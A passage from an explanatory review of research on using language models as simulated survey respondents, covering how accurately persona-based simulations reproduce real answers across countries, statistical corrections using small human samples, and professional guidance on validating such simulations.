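The most detailed personas come from asking people about themselves at length. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The interviewer chose follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered long surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

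In a later version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and predicted their answers to other questions from the US General Social Survey. With only demographic facts, it was right 60.4 percent of the time, about as often as always giving the most common answer would have been. With a short self-description by the participant, it did no better, at 59.7 percent. The interview raised accuracy to 69.4 percent, the survey answers to 69.3 percent, and the two together to 72.8 percent. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time.

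The extra information also made the simulated people less generic. With demographic facts alone, a simulation's answers matched those of a simulation of no particular person 75 percent of the time and those of the actual person 61 percent of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers changed these figures to 64 and 73 percent. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70 to 87 percent of the spread among real people. Each simulated person's opinions also became less consistent with one another, though they were still more consistent than a real person's.

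Richer descriptions did not help Claude predict behaviour in the economic games. Its predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone, and its simulated players still acted more like the rational, self-interested players of economic theory than real people did. In the experiments, simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones, down from 8.2 times with demographic facts alone. Market researchers can therefore expect the method to be worse at predicting what people will do than what they say they think.

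Fine-tuning and interviews work well together. Qwen3.5-27B reached 69.0 percent with the interviews and surveys, and 75.2 percent after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. With the same training but only demographic facts, it reached 62.2 percent. A conventional statistical model with demographic facts and survey answers scored 72.6 percent, about the same as Claude with both sources. But the statistical model also needed other people's answers to the question it was predicting, while Claude's method can be applied to a question that nobody has answered yet.

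All the interviews were in English and took place in the United States, so the study can't show whether a model would make equally good use of a Swahili interview with someone from Mombasa. Several of the researchers have founded companies that sell simulations, although they collected the data first.

### What a larger model adds

Using a larger model is the easiest change, but it doesn't reliably help. Abels and colleagues found no clear effect of size when the prompt named only a country or no country, but larger models tended to do better with demographic or value personas. A plausible reason is that larger models are better at using a description, and a country label contains very little information.

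Model size made little difference after the fine-tuning by Cao and colleagues. All seven models, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, had average scores between 0.80 and 0.83, including Vicuna, the oldest and weakest family. In Ziaei's test without fine-tuning, GPT-4o was right 52.8 percent of the time, the open model Llama 3.1 70B 50.7 percent, Claude Opus 4 48.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.0 percent.

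None of those models is among the strongest available today. Newer models seem to have an advantage, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 far outperformed the open models in the tests by Bang and colleagues. But the interview study suggests that good information about people matters more than a stronger model. Given the same interviews and surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.8 points more accurate than the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, while giving Claude those interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts raised its accuracy by 12.4 points.

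### The data these methods need

The most accurate methods require data from the people the model is meant to stand in for. Value personas for Ghana require Ghanaians' answers to ten survey questions, an interview-based agent requires a two-hour interview with the person it simulates, and even adding a sentence of local findings to the prompt requires a survey. The countries that models represent worst often have the fewest surveys, which makes these methods hardest to apply there.

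Fine-tuning can partly work without data from the target country. Cao and colleagues' model improved on African countries that were not in its training data, though mostly on questions that respondents in other countries had already answered. Value personas might also work with data from another country. To test this, researchers could simulate Ghanaian respondents with personas based on Nigerian respondents and measure how much accuracy they lose, since they already have real answers from both countries.

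Where individual data exist, researchers can use these methods to ask new questions of simulated versions of an old survey's respondents, such as a country's WVS sample. But the simulated answers will reflect the values people had when they were interviewed, perhaps in 2018, and the sample will still exclude anyone the survey missed.

Building a panel from new interviews saves money only if researchers use it many times. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, not much less than the cost of a face-to-face survey interview in South Africa. Using only a random fifth of each transcript still gave an accuracy of 67.1 percent, so interviews might not need to be nearly as long. For a single question, however, it would usually be simpler to ask people directly, or to use a few of their answers to correct the simulated estimate.

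## How to check a simulation against real people in each country

A few hundred answers from real people can show whether a simulation works for one task in one country. The check is done separately for each country and has four steps: choosing the quantity the simulation should estimate, measuring it in real people, comparing the simulated and real values, and testing whether a method without a language model would have come closer.

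### Choosing the quantity

| Quantity wanted | What to compare | A baseline without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of countries | Correlation of national averages | Averages of neighbouring countries |
| National level | Gap in points | The last survey's result |
| Distribution of answers | JSD | The distribution in neighbouring countries |
| An individual's answer | Correlation or accuracy within the country | A regression, or the most common answer |
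| Effect of an intervention | Gap between the simulated and real effects | No effect, or the average effect in earlier experiments |

The choice matters because a simulation can get one of these right and another badly wrong. A charity deciding where to work may need only a correct ranking of countries, while a newspaper reporting how many Kenyans trust the police needs an accurate figure.

### How many people to ask

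If a share *p* of the population gives a certain answer, a random sample of *n* people has a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. In that case, it takes 385 people to estimate a percentage within 5 points and 97 to estimate it within 10. For 60 countries, the totals are 23,100 and 5,820 people. Alexander's South African survey cost about 720 kronor per interview. At that rate, the 60-country survey would cost 16.6 million or 4.2 million kronor.

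Real surveys usually need more than 385 people because interviewers often visit several households in the same village, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. Statisticians express the lost information as a design effect *d*. Bang and colleagues note that *n* respondents then provide only as much information as *n*/*d* randomly chosen ones. With a design effect of 1.5, a survey needs 578 people instead of 385. A researcher who wants the same precision for young Kenyans alone needs 578 young Kenyans.

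To measure the effect of an intervention on a percentage to within 5 points, a researcher needs 769 people who receive it and 769 who don't in each country, or 92,280 people across 60 countries. For a ranking of countries, the number of countries matters more than the number of people in each. A correlation of 0.5 across 10 countries is compatible with a true value from −0.19 to 0.86, while across 60 countries the range is 0.28 to 0.67.

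For simulated users, the relevant sample size is the number of conversations. Seshadri and colleagues' 160 conversations per group can estimate the agent's success rate to within about 8 percentage points at best, because each person held four conversations and their results may be correlated.

A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong people, such as only graduates recruited online in Nairobi.

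### Passing, failing and not knowing

The researcher should set a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the simulated and real figures, before seeing the human answers. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, used 10 percentage points when comparing the average of six models with human answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. Each gap has a margin of error that allows for sampling error in both figures. The simulation passes if the whole margin lies within 10 points and fails if all of it lies beyond 10 points. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

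Under this rule, and assuming the simulated figure has no sampling error of its own, a simulation checked against a sample of 385 people passes if it comes within 5 points of the sample's result and fails if it misses by more than 15. With a sample of 97, it passes only if it matches almost exactly and fails if it misses by more than 20 points. The smaller sample can therefore be used to detect a bad simulation, though even a good one will rarely pass.

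Unresolved results are common even with full national surveys. Zerhoudi examined 14,388 differences between pairs of countries in the share of people choosing a given answer. The simulation passed on 20 percent of them and failed on 32 percent, and the remaining 48 percent were unresolved.

### A baseline without a model

A simulation that passes may still be useless if a simpler method does better. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 questions that an American poll had repeated within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as well as 286 randomly chosen respondents would have, while the models on their own did as well as 18 to 86 respondents. An old survey is a weaker guide where the last one took place in 2018, but including it in the comparison takes little effort. The comparison can also include the average of neighbouring countries, which beat Qwen on 41 of 42 European questions.

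Researchers can also run the same model without the persona. Otherwise, they might credit the persona for accuracy that the model's default answers already had. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, made this comparison with Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B on 31 World Values Survey questions, using real American respondents. Adding up to eight facts about each person did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions but fell sharply on a few questions and for some small groups.

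The baseline can have an unfair advantage too. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared language models with a baseline statistical model in the 27 European Union countries. The statistical model's predictions included an estimate of each country's real level, so they were bound to reproduce much of the difference between national averages. The paper therefore reports the comparison of national averages only for the language models.

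### A climate experiment in 62 countries

Researchers often check a simulation on a quantity they have data for and hope it is also accurate on the one they need. Li and Ji (2026) tested this hope in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. One exercise was to write a letter to future generations, and one message described the agreement among climate scientists. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, people planted through a work task. Belief and policy support were already on scales from 0 to 100, and Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same scale.

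GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant from a profile that included country, age, education, household appliances and political views. If the real person had received an intervention (a message or exercise), the prompt included its text. Li and Ji measured two errors. The response error is the average gap between a real person's answer and the simulated one. An intervention's effect is the average answer with it minus the average answer without it, and the effect error is the gap between the real effect and the simulated one.

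| Method | Response error (points) | Effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Two regression methods | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models' response errors were on average only 1.07 times as large as those of the regressions, but their effect errors were 2.10 times as large. To see how this can happen, suppose real people score 60 without a message and 63 with it. A simulation that gives 70 and 73 misses both answers by 10 points but gets the 3-point effect right, while one that gives 61 and 61 misses the answers by only 1 and 2 points but shows no effect.

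The comparison shows that two methods with nearly the same response error can have very different effect errors. It doesn't show that forecasting with a language model is twice as bad as some available alternative, because the regressions had a large advantage. Li and Ji fitted them separately to the responses of real people who had received each intervention, so nobody could use such a regression to forecast an experiment that hasn't taken place.

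Accurate answers for a country were also a poor guide to whether the estimated effects there were reliable. The correlation between response error and effect error was 0.10 across countries, models and prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the smallest response errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors. Chance alone would produce one or two matches.

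Noise in the experiment probably explains part of this weak relationship. Each country supplied about 80 people per intervention on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of about 4 points, and even a perfect forecast would appear to miss by about 3 points. Noise of that size would pull any correlation toward zero. This rough calculation is not in the paper.

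The experiment with prompts is more worrying because it follows the steps a careful researcher would take. Li and Ji tried several prompts for simulating 5,093 people who had received no intervention, and looked for the ones that best reproduced those people's answers. The prompt with the smallest response error in all three models included the real answers of six similar people from the same country. In the full test, this prompt increased the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's effect error for planting trees rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

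Another prompt instructed the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a researcher choosing prompts by response error alone would not consistently have chosen it.

Li and Ji suggest that the models infer what people do from what they believe. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation and 0.75 when the simulation used the prompt about values. This can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt about values produced the strongest correlation but also the smallest overall errors in effects. When the researchers rewrote three interventions to argue against climate action, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but the effects on tree planting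 followed no consistent pattern.

Two other climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27, also showed no consistent relationship between the two errors. All three models are small and old, and all three experiments are about climate change, so larger models or other topics might give a different result.

A model can accurately forecast which interventions work best and still misjudge how well they work. Hou and Wang cite a study of American experiments in which GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The calibration slope was 0.56, so a forecast effect of 10 points corresponded to a real one of about 5.6.

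In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well. But when the task was to pick the group most favourable to something, as a marketing team might, they picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

### What counts as validation

Many studies rely on weaker evidence than a comparison between the model and real people on the quantity being studied. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reviewed how researchers justify replacing people with models. Some researchers show that readers can't tell simulated text from human text, that the model's answers fit economic theory, or that an expert finds them plausible. Others reproduce known experiments with the model and then apply it to new ones. Hullman and colleagues call all of these heuristic validation, because they make a simulation more credible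 but don't guarantee that it will be accurate on a new question.

In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checked only effects that were significant in people would miss this.

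Hullman and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in econometrics, set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones without correction. One is that the model must not have seen the test questions or similar ones in training, because its score would then overstate how well it does on new questions. This is hard to verify for the strongest models, whose developers don't publish their training data.

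The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose a simulation overestimates support for a policy by 3 points in Kenya and underestimates it by 3 points in Germany. Its average error is zero, but the difference between the countries is off by 6 points. A researcher can rule out such a pattern only with the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

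Hullman and colleagues consider uncorrected simulation suitable for exploratory work, such as finding faults in a questionnaire or choosing which of many designs to try on people. They recommend combining simulated answers with answers from a human sample, and statistically correcting the simulation's errors, when drawing conclusions about people.

### Correcting the error with a small sample

The most common correction is rectification, which estimates the model's error on a small human sample and subtracts it. A researcher simulates a large number of people, *N*, whose demographic details are known, for example from a census. The researcher also asks *n* real people the question and simulates those same people. The corrected estimate is

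estimate = *Ȳ<sub>n</sub>* − *λ*(*S̄<sub>n</sub>* − *S̄<sub>N</sub>*)

Here *Ȳ<sub>n</sub>* is the average real answer in the small sample, *S̄<sub>n</sub>* is the average simulated answer for the same people, and *S̄<sub>N</sub>* is the average simulated answer for the large group. The number *λ* sets how much weight the simulation gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Suppose 55 percent of 100 real Kenyans support a law, while the model predicts 72 percent for those 100 people and 70 percent for the large group. With *λ* = 1, the model's error is 17 points, and subtracting it from 70 gives 53 percent. The model's predictions were far too high, but the error cancels out. The simulation only moves the estimate from 55 to 53, to allow for the chance that the 100 people included slightly too many likely supporters.

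Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on American surveys about diet, economics and politics, using 100 human answers for each question. They report that uncorrected simulations missed the true average by 24 to 86 percent of its value. Rectification cut this error, or bias, to below 5 percent and increased the effective sample size, the number of human answers that would be equally precise on their own, by up to 14 percent.

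These headline figures need qualification. The 24 percent figure is for a baseline that used no language model, while the four simulation methods averaged 35 to 86 percent. After correction with the best *λ*, they averaged 2.8 to 5.4 percent, so one method stayed slightly above 5 percent. The 14 percent gain came from one method on the diet question, and the best average gain over the three questions was 6.9 percent. The models were also small, and the best known was GPT-4o mini.

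Most of the fall in bias comes from the human answers. A random sample of 100 people has no systematic error, and the corrected estimates stayed close to the human ones because the best *λ* averaged only about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for economics and 0.05 for politics. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulation full weight instead, the effective sample shrank by 32 to 43 percent on average, so it would have been better to use the human answers alone.

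Correcting for a whole population can also increase the error for some groups within it. On the diet question, the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. A single correction pooled over many countries could do the same to any country whose error differs from the average, so each country needs its own human sample.

### Why the gain is small

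The gain depends on how well the model distinguishes one person from another. When the simulated group is very large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample, and the variance of the estimate is about Var(*Y* − *λS*)/*n*. The best choice of *λ* reduces this to Var(*Y*)(1 − *r*²)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. The effective sample size is therefore

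*n* / (1 − *r*²)

Wei and Zhu (2026) give the same formula in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. The gains in this table are calculated from the formula, not results from any of the studies.

| Correlation *r* | Gain in effective sample | 100 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.09% | 100.1 |
| 0.21 | 4.6% | 104.6 |
| 0.35 | 14% | 114 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 133 |
| 0.70 | 96% | 196 |

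Because the correlation is squared, a small one adds almost nothing. Wang's small models reached a correlation of at most 0.028 within European countries, which would add less than one person to a sample of 1,000. The regression in the same experiment reached 0.21. A model could predict exactly how Kenya differs from Germany and still add nothing here, because the correction for Kenya uses only differences among Kenyans.

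Wei and Zhu measured the gains for 83 questions in two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the large group. For national averages, the best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6 to 2.8 percent, while conventional statistical models trained on human answers to the same questions increased it by roughly 7 to 12 percent. The gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages, so researchers have to check the benefit of a correction for the specific quantity they want to estimate.

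Language models have an advantage when a question is new. Without any training answers, GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health with a correlation of 0.44, about as well as a statistical model trained on almost 1,000 people. By the formula, that correlation would increase the effective sample by 24 percent. But health is easier to predict from age, work and income than most opinions are.

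Stronger models and richer descriptions should raise the correlation, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people's own inconsistency limits how high it can go. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as happy using those answers alone. That is probably true when the gain is 3 percent, but it may not be when interviews are costly and the gain is 25 percent.

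Another method combines a model's estimate of the national result with real survey answers. Bang and colleagues treat the simulated result as if it came from *w* extra respondents and average it with the answers from *n* real people. If *w* matches the model's usual accuracy, the combined estimate is on average as accurate as a survey of *n* + *w* people. On questions from Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, the best model was equivalent to 17 respondents. A sample of 97 would then count as 114, but a sample of 385 only as 402.

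Unlike rectification, this method leaves some of the model's bias in the result. Researchers also have to estimate *w* from other surveys. Bang and colleagues found that rough estimates still helped on average in all 128 combinations of model and survey data, whether 5, 20 or 100 real respondents were added. But the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's total squared error, so an average gain doesn't rule out a large error on a particular question.

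### Where no survey exists

If people in other countries have answered the same question, their answers can be used to partly correct a simulation. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated results in five others. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting errors from unrelated questions instead raised the average error to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on using errors from the same question.

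The correction works best when a model makes a similar error in every country. It removed only 1.9 points of error in the third of questions where the error varied most between countries, compared with 12.3 points where it varied least. The corrected figure equals the real average of the seven countries plus the difference the models predict between the new country and those seven. Researchers should therefore test whether the real average is just as accurate without a model.

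Earlier surveys can help show how uncertain a simulated figure is, even if they asked different questions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes measuring the simulations' errors on past tasks that have human data, and using them to widen the margin of error on the new task. If simulations were off by up to 15 points in nearly all past surveys, the new result needs a margin of at least 15 points. This margin is guaranteed only if the new task is as similar to the past ones as if it had been picked at random from the same set. A first survey in a poor country with few internet users would not meet this condition if the past surveys were from Europe.

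Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human answers because models tend to err in the same direction. When the best model in the tests by Bang and colleagues was off by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Disagreement is more informative and helps decide where to interview people first. Zerhoudi set aside the 20 percent of country differences on which the models disagreed most, as if sending them to human respondents. Among differences with a clear verdict, the share that failed was 63.7 percent before this step and 54.8 percent afterward, so more than half still failed.

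To check a simulated intervention effect, Li and Ji recommend testing the simulation against experiments with a similar logic or running a small pilot. If neither is possible, a researcher can reverse the argument of a message and see whether the simulated effect also reverses. A simulation that fails this test is probably not responding to the message's content, and one that passes may still get the size of the effect wrong.

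Even a small sample of real people can catch the worst mistakes. A sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to estimate a national figure. But if 27 of the 30 agree with a statement and nearly all the simulated people disagree, the model has probably reversed the scale or is badly wrong about the country's views.

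## The case for and against use without a check in each country

Some companies already sell survey "samples" that contain no human answers. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), singles out this practice as particularly risky. Most other supporters of simulation recommend it for early work and want researchers to ask real people before anyone makes a final decision. The practical dispute is therefore about how far a firm or government can go before asking anyone in the country concerned, and what it should do where asking is hard.

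### When the alternative is no data

Human surveys have gaps too. Online panels miss people without internet access, and the World Values Survey leaves out many countries. *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, from the market research firm Naxion, describes real consumers as "reluctant or scarce, sometimes unreliable". For some countries and topics, the choice may be between a simulation and no data. A simulation then has some value, because the best model tested by Bang and colleagues was as informative on Afrobarometer questions as 17 randomly chosen people.

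But interviewing 17 people is not hard. At the price per person of Alexander's South African survey, it would cost about 12,000 kronor, although so small a survey would probably cost more per person. The figure of 17 is also an average for countries that have surveys. Rothschild and colleagues think simulated answers are probably least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where simulation would save the most money. They give no measurements, but the study of life satisfaction in 64 countries also suggests this.

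An official without a survey may still have a census, results from a neighbouring country and colleagues who live in the area. But officials have their own national stereotypes, and a model's guess could be better than theirs. Researchers could test this by asking officials or aid workers to predict a survey's results before it takes place, then comparing their errors with a model's. If the model did better, the case for using it where no survey exists would be much stronger.

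### Rough directions and the Colgate study

A designer with a hundred ideas needs only a rough sense of which ones are promising. The best commercial evidence that models can provide this is a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. It used 57 surveys with 9,300 participants in total. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans saw an idea for a personal care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same ideas while playing people who matched the participants in age, income and other characteristics.

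When the researchers asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models write a short reaction instead. A program compared the meaning of each reaction with that of five reference statements, one for each rating, and gave each rating a probability based on how similar its statement was to the reaction. This raised the similarity between GPT-4o's distribution of answers and the human one from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

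The best-known result, "90 percent of human test–retest reliability", measures how well the simulation reproduced differences in the products' average ratings. Instead of questioning people twice, the researchers randomly split each human sample in half, correlated the products' average ratings in the two halves, and repeated this 2,000 times. The correlation between simulated and human averages was about 90 percent as high as the correlation between the two halves. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this doesn't mean the models predicted 90 percent of purchases or of individual answers.

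A perfect simulation could score above 100 percent, because each half of a human sample contains chance error. If the two halves had a correlation of 0.75, which is roughly consistent with the published figures, a simulation that gave every product's true average would have a correlation of √0.75, or 0.87, with either half, and would score 115 percent. This calculation is not in the paper. A score of 90 percent is still useful for screening. The simulation also did better than a conventional statistical model, which scored 65 percent after being trained on human answers to half of the surveys.

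All the participants were American, and the products were meant for the American market. The researchers attribute the method's success to the large amount of online discussion about such products, and say it won't work on topics that models know little about. They also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys. The study therefore gives little reason to expect 90 percent in Kenya, where the products and the discussion of them may differ.

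*Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes*, by the consultancy Bain & Company, also reports that simulated customers reproduced about 90 percent of the key results of an earlier study. But Bain built the simulated customers from data on earlier respondents, so this result doesn't show what a model can do in a country where no such data exists.

The Colgate researchers propose screening ideas with simulated consumers and testing the most promising ones on people. Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, by the entrepreneur Adriana Rocha, suggests simulating reactions to 100 ideas, testing ten on real consumers and launching three. *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), from Britain's Market Research Society (MRS), suggests using simulation to predict how consumers in new geographic markets might behave before a company pays for studies there. But it warns that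 simulated reactions to advertising are poor at detecting cultural misalignment, which is one of the main things a company needs to check for when entering a new country.

If a company tests only the ten ideas that a simulation rated highest on real people, it can learn which of them the simulation overrated, but not which good ideas it rejected. For example, a model's stereotype of Kenyans could lead it to give a low rating to a product they would have liked. The company could estimate how often this happens by also testing a few randomly chosen rejects on people.

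### Carrying trust from one country to the next

A simulation that has worked in ten countries could still fail in many others, though a developer might argue that it will probably work in the eleventh. If it fails in a quarter of all countries, it still has about a 6 percent chance of passing in ten picked at random. Even with random selection, it would take 59 passes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails in fewer than one country in 20. In practice, researchers first check countries with good surveys, where models also tend to do better.

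Checks in similar countries are more informative, so results from Uganda and Tanzania are probably a better guide to Kenya than results from Sweden and Japan. But Zerhoudi's correction based on other countries helped little on the questions where errors varied most, and a researcher can't identify those questions without human answers from several countries.

Rothschild and colleagues advise against assuming that good performance on one task will carry over to another. For example, a model that translates questionnaires well into Spanish and Chinese may do much worse in another language. They also warn that a check can become outdated because populations change and developers update their models.

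### Whether checking removes the saving

If each new question needs human answers in every country, there may be little reason to simulate the answers. This objection is serious for opinion surveys, where the human answers may be enough by themselves.

The time a check takes is a much weaker objection when one check covers many uses. The human conversations that Seshadri and colleagues held in Kenya took about 25 hours, less than 4 percent of the time people would need to hold all the conversations that Yao and colleagues simulated. A developer could reuse the simulated customers for each new version of the agent and repeat the check only occasionally. A company with a hundred product ideas could save time in a similar way by checking the simulation on ten of them before using it to screen them all.

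### Agents that nobody tests for a country

Requiring a check could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A developer who has no human data from Kenya may test a customer-service agent only with simulated Americans and release it in Kenya anyway. Even rough simulations of Kenyan customers might have revealed obvious faults. Simulated callers with Korean names, for example, showed that voice agents confused family names with given names.

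The opposite risk is that the developer will tune the agent to customers who don't exist. For example, a developer who keeps improving an agent's score with the overly polite simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* may not make the agent any better at handling short, unclear requests.

Both arguments can be right, because finding a fault requires less realism than showing that there are none. If an agent can't find a simulated customer's record because of the order of the customer's names, a developer can confirm the fault by looking at the database, even if the customer was unrealistic in every other way. But if the agent succeeds with a thousand simulated Kenyans, the result applies to real Kenyans only if they behave like the simulated ones. Developers can therefore use unchecked simulated users to find faults in any country, but shouldn't use them to decide that an agent is ready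 for release there.

### Answers that sound right

In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter, who writes about political campaigns, argues that simulated voters can mislead people because their answers usually sound reasonable. Porter cites a comparison with American election surveys in which 48 percent of the statistical relationships in the simulated answers differed significantly from those in the human answers. In nearly a third of these cases, the relationship was in the opposite direction.

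Rocha's team saw the problem in Peru when it compared real families with simulated versions of them. The real and simulated families largely agreed on how to divide a household budget. But one mother was terrified that her children might leave home, while the simulated mother called this "a challenge, but I would feel proud". A simulated 86-year-old grandmother said she would order groceries with smartphone apps, while her real counterpart didn't own a mobile phone. Published statistics on internet use could have exposed the error about the grandmother, but only interviewing the mother could have exposed the error about her.

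Common quality checks can also give false reassurance. When the Colgate researchers left out the personas' age, income and other characteristics, Gemini's distribution of ratings matched the human one slightly better, with a similarity of 0.91. But its score for reproducing differences between products fell from 92 to 50 percent.

Repeating a simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat with people and with simulated respondents in three weekly waves. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on their research centre's blog, the best simulation method scored 0.86 for reproducing its own results, close to the human samples' 0.87. But agreement between simulated and human answers averaged below 0.50 under almost all conditions.

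Defenders can reply that human surveys also produce plausible errors, for example when respondents want to look good. They are right, and surveys should be treated with caution too. But with a random sample of people, statisticians can at least calculate how large the sampling error is likely to be. Adding more simulated people reduces only the random variation in the output, so the result can look extremely precise and still be far from the truth.

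The harm is greater when the error is a national stereotype. When an official says that people in a certain country don't want to work, colleagues may challenge it as an opinion, but the same belief looks like evidence when a simulated survey reports that "68 percent would stop working". A defender might answer that the official would have acted on the stereotype anyway, and that a clearly labelled simulation is easier to question than a private belief. The label helps only if it stays with the number when somebody copies the number into a briefing or a news report.

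### If the simulation were always right

Even perfectly accurate simulations would face the objection that no real person gave the answers. Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of a debate. Porter objects that "no voter actually gave" the answer, whether or not it is right. Verian, a research agency that often works for governments, similarly says that simulated answers lack the "legitimacy" of real ones, especially for public policy and democratic decisions. Rothschild and colleagues ask whether simulated answers should count as public opinion at all, and say that researchers have not agreed on this.

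One argument against replacing people with models is that asking people does more than collect information. A person can refuse to answer, reject the question, raise a problem the researcher had not thought of, or change their mind after thinking about it. People may also accept a decision more readily if those in charge asked them first. Even a perfect prediction of their answers would provide only the information. The loss would be largest in countries whose people already have little influence over the companies and aid agencies that affect them.

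However, ordinary surveys give most people no say either. A national sample of 1,000 people leaves out nearly everyone, and those it includes usually have to choose from fixed answers. Statisticians use national surveys to estimate opinion in small areas where they may have asked only a few people, and few would say that this silences the residents. A company's accurate forecast of which toothpaste will sell also seems to wrong nobody.

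The reply works for toothpaste but not for every decision. A government sometimes owes people a hearing, for example before it changes their benefits, and even a perfect forecast does not give them one. A standard survey may not be enough of a hearing either, so the objection supports public meetings and elections at least as much as polls. The assumption of perfect accuracy also can't hold for long without human answers, because opinions change and we would have to keep asking people to know that a simulation was still right.

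### Where professional bodies draw the line

Guidance from research organisations varies in strictness, but all of it allows simulation in early work. Rothschild and colleagues limit it to clearly labelled pretests, pilot studies and exploratory work, and see serious risks to validity in using it further. They warn that even in early work, relying too much on simulated respondents can lead researchers to word questions to fit the model's assumptions rather than the population.

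The AAPOR task force considers it crucial, when a model is used to predict answers, to test it on the task at hand against answers from people in the target population. When that population is a country, this means checking the model in that country. AAPOR commissioned and accepted the task force's report, but the opinions in it are the task force's own.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, a global association of researchers, share a code of conduct that ESOMAR's members must follow. According to ICC (2025), more than 60 associations in over 50 countries have endorsed it. The current version, from September 2025, allows synthetic personas. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code (2025), researchers must tell clients when they use them and how far humans oversee the work. They must also reflect the target group as accurately as possible, admit gaps in how well the data represent it,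 and keep findings separate from their own interpretation. The code does not specifically require a comparison with real people in each country. An agency could therefore follow the disclosure rules and still sell an inaccurate simulation of Ethiopians, although the code also requires it to make sure that the data adequately support its conclusions.

MRS takes a similar position to AAPOR's task force. It says that AI is good at generating hypotheses but should not make final decisions, and that companies should validate simulated data on hard-to-reach groups against real findings. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that high-quality human data remain essential to trustworthy research. Its researchers don't reject the technology, though. *Generative AI in Survey Research* (Barari, Lerner and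 colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should match each use of AI to what they need it for.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept much of the evidence, including that models make errors, that these errors differ by country, and that a rough guess is sometimes useful. They can still disagree about which groups need a check, who would be harmed by a mistake, and whether a simulated result is a hypothesis or a finding.

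The case for checking each country is that errors differ between populations, but they also differ between groups within a country. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate differed more between speakers of two American dialects than between the countries. If Kenya and Nigeria need separate checks, Nairobi and the rural north of Kenya may need them too. Since nobody can check every group, a workable rule is to check those that the decision will treat differently and those that an error would hurt most. These may be countries, age groups or speakers of a particular language.

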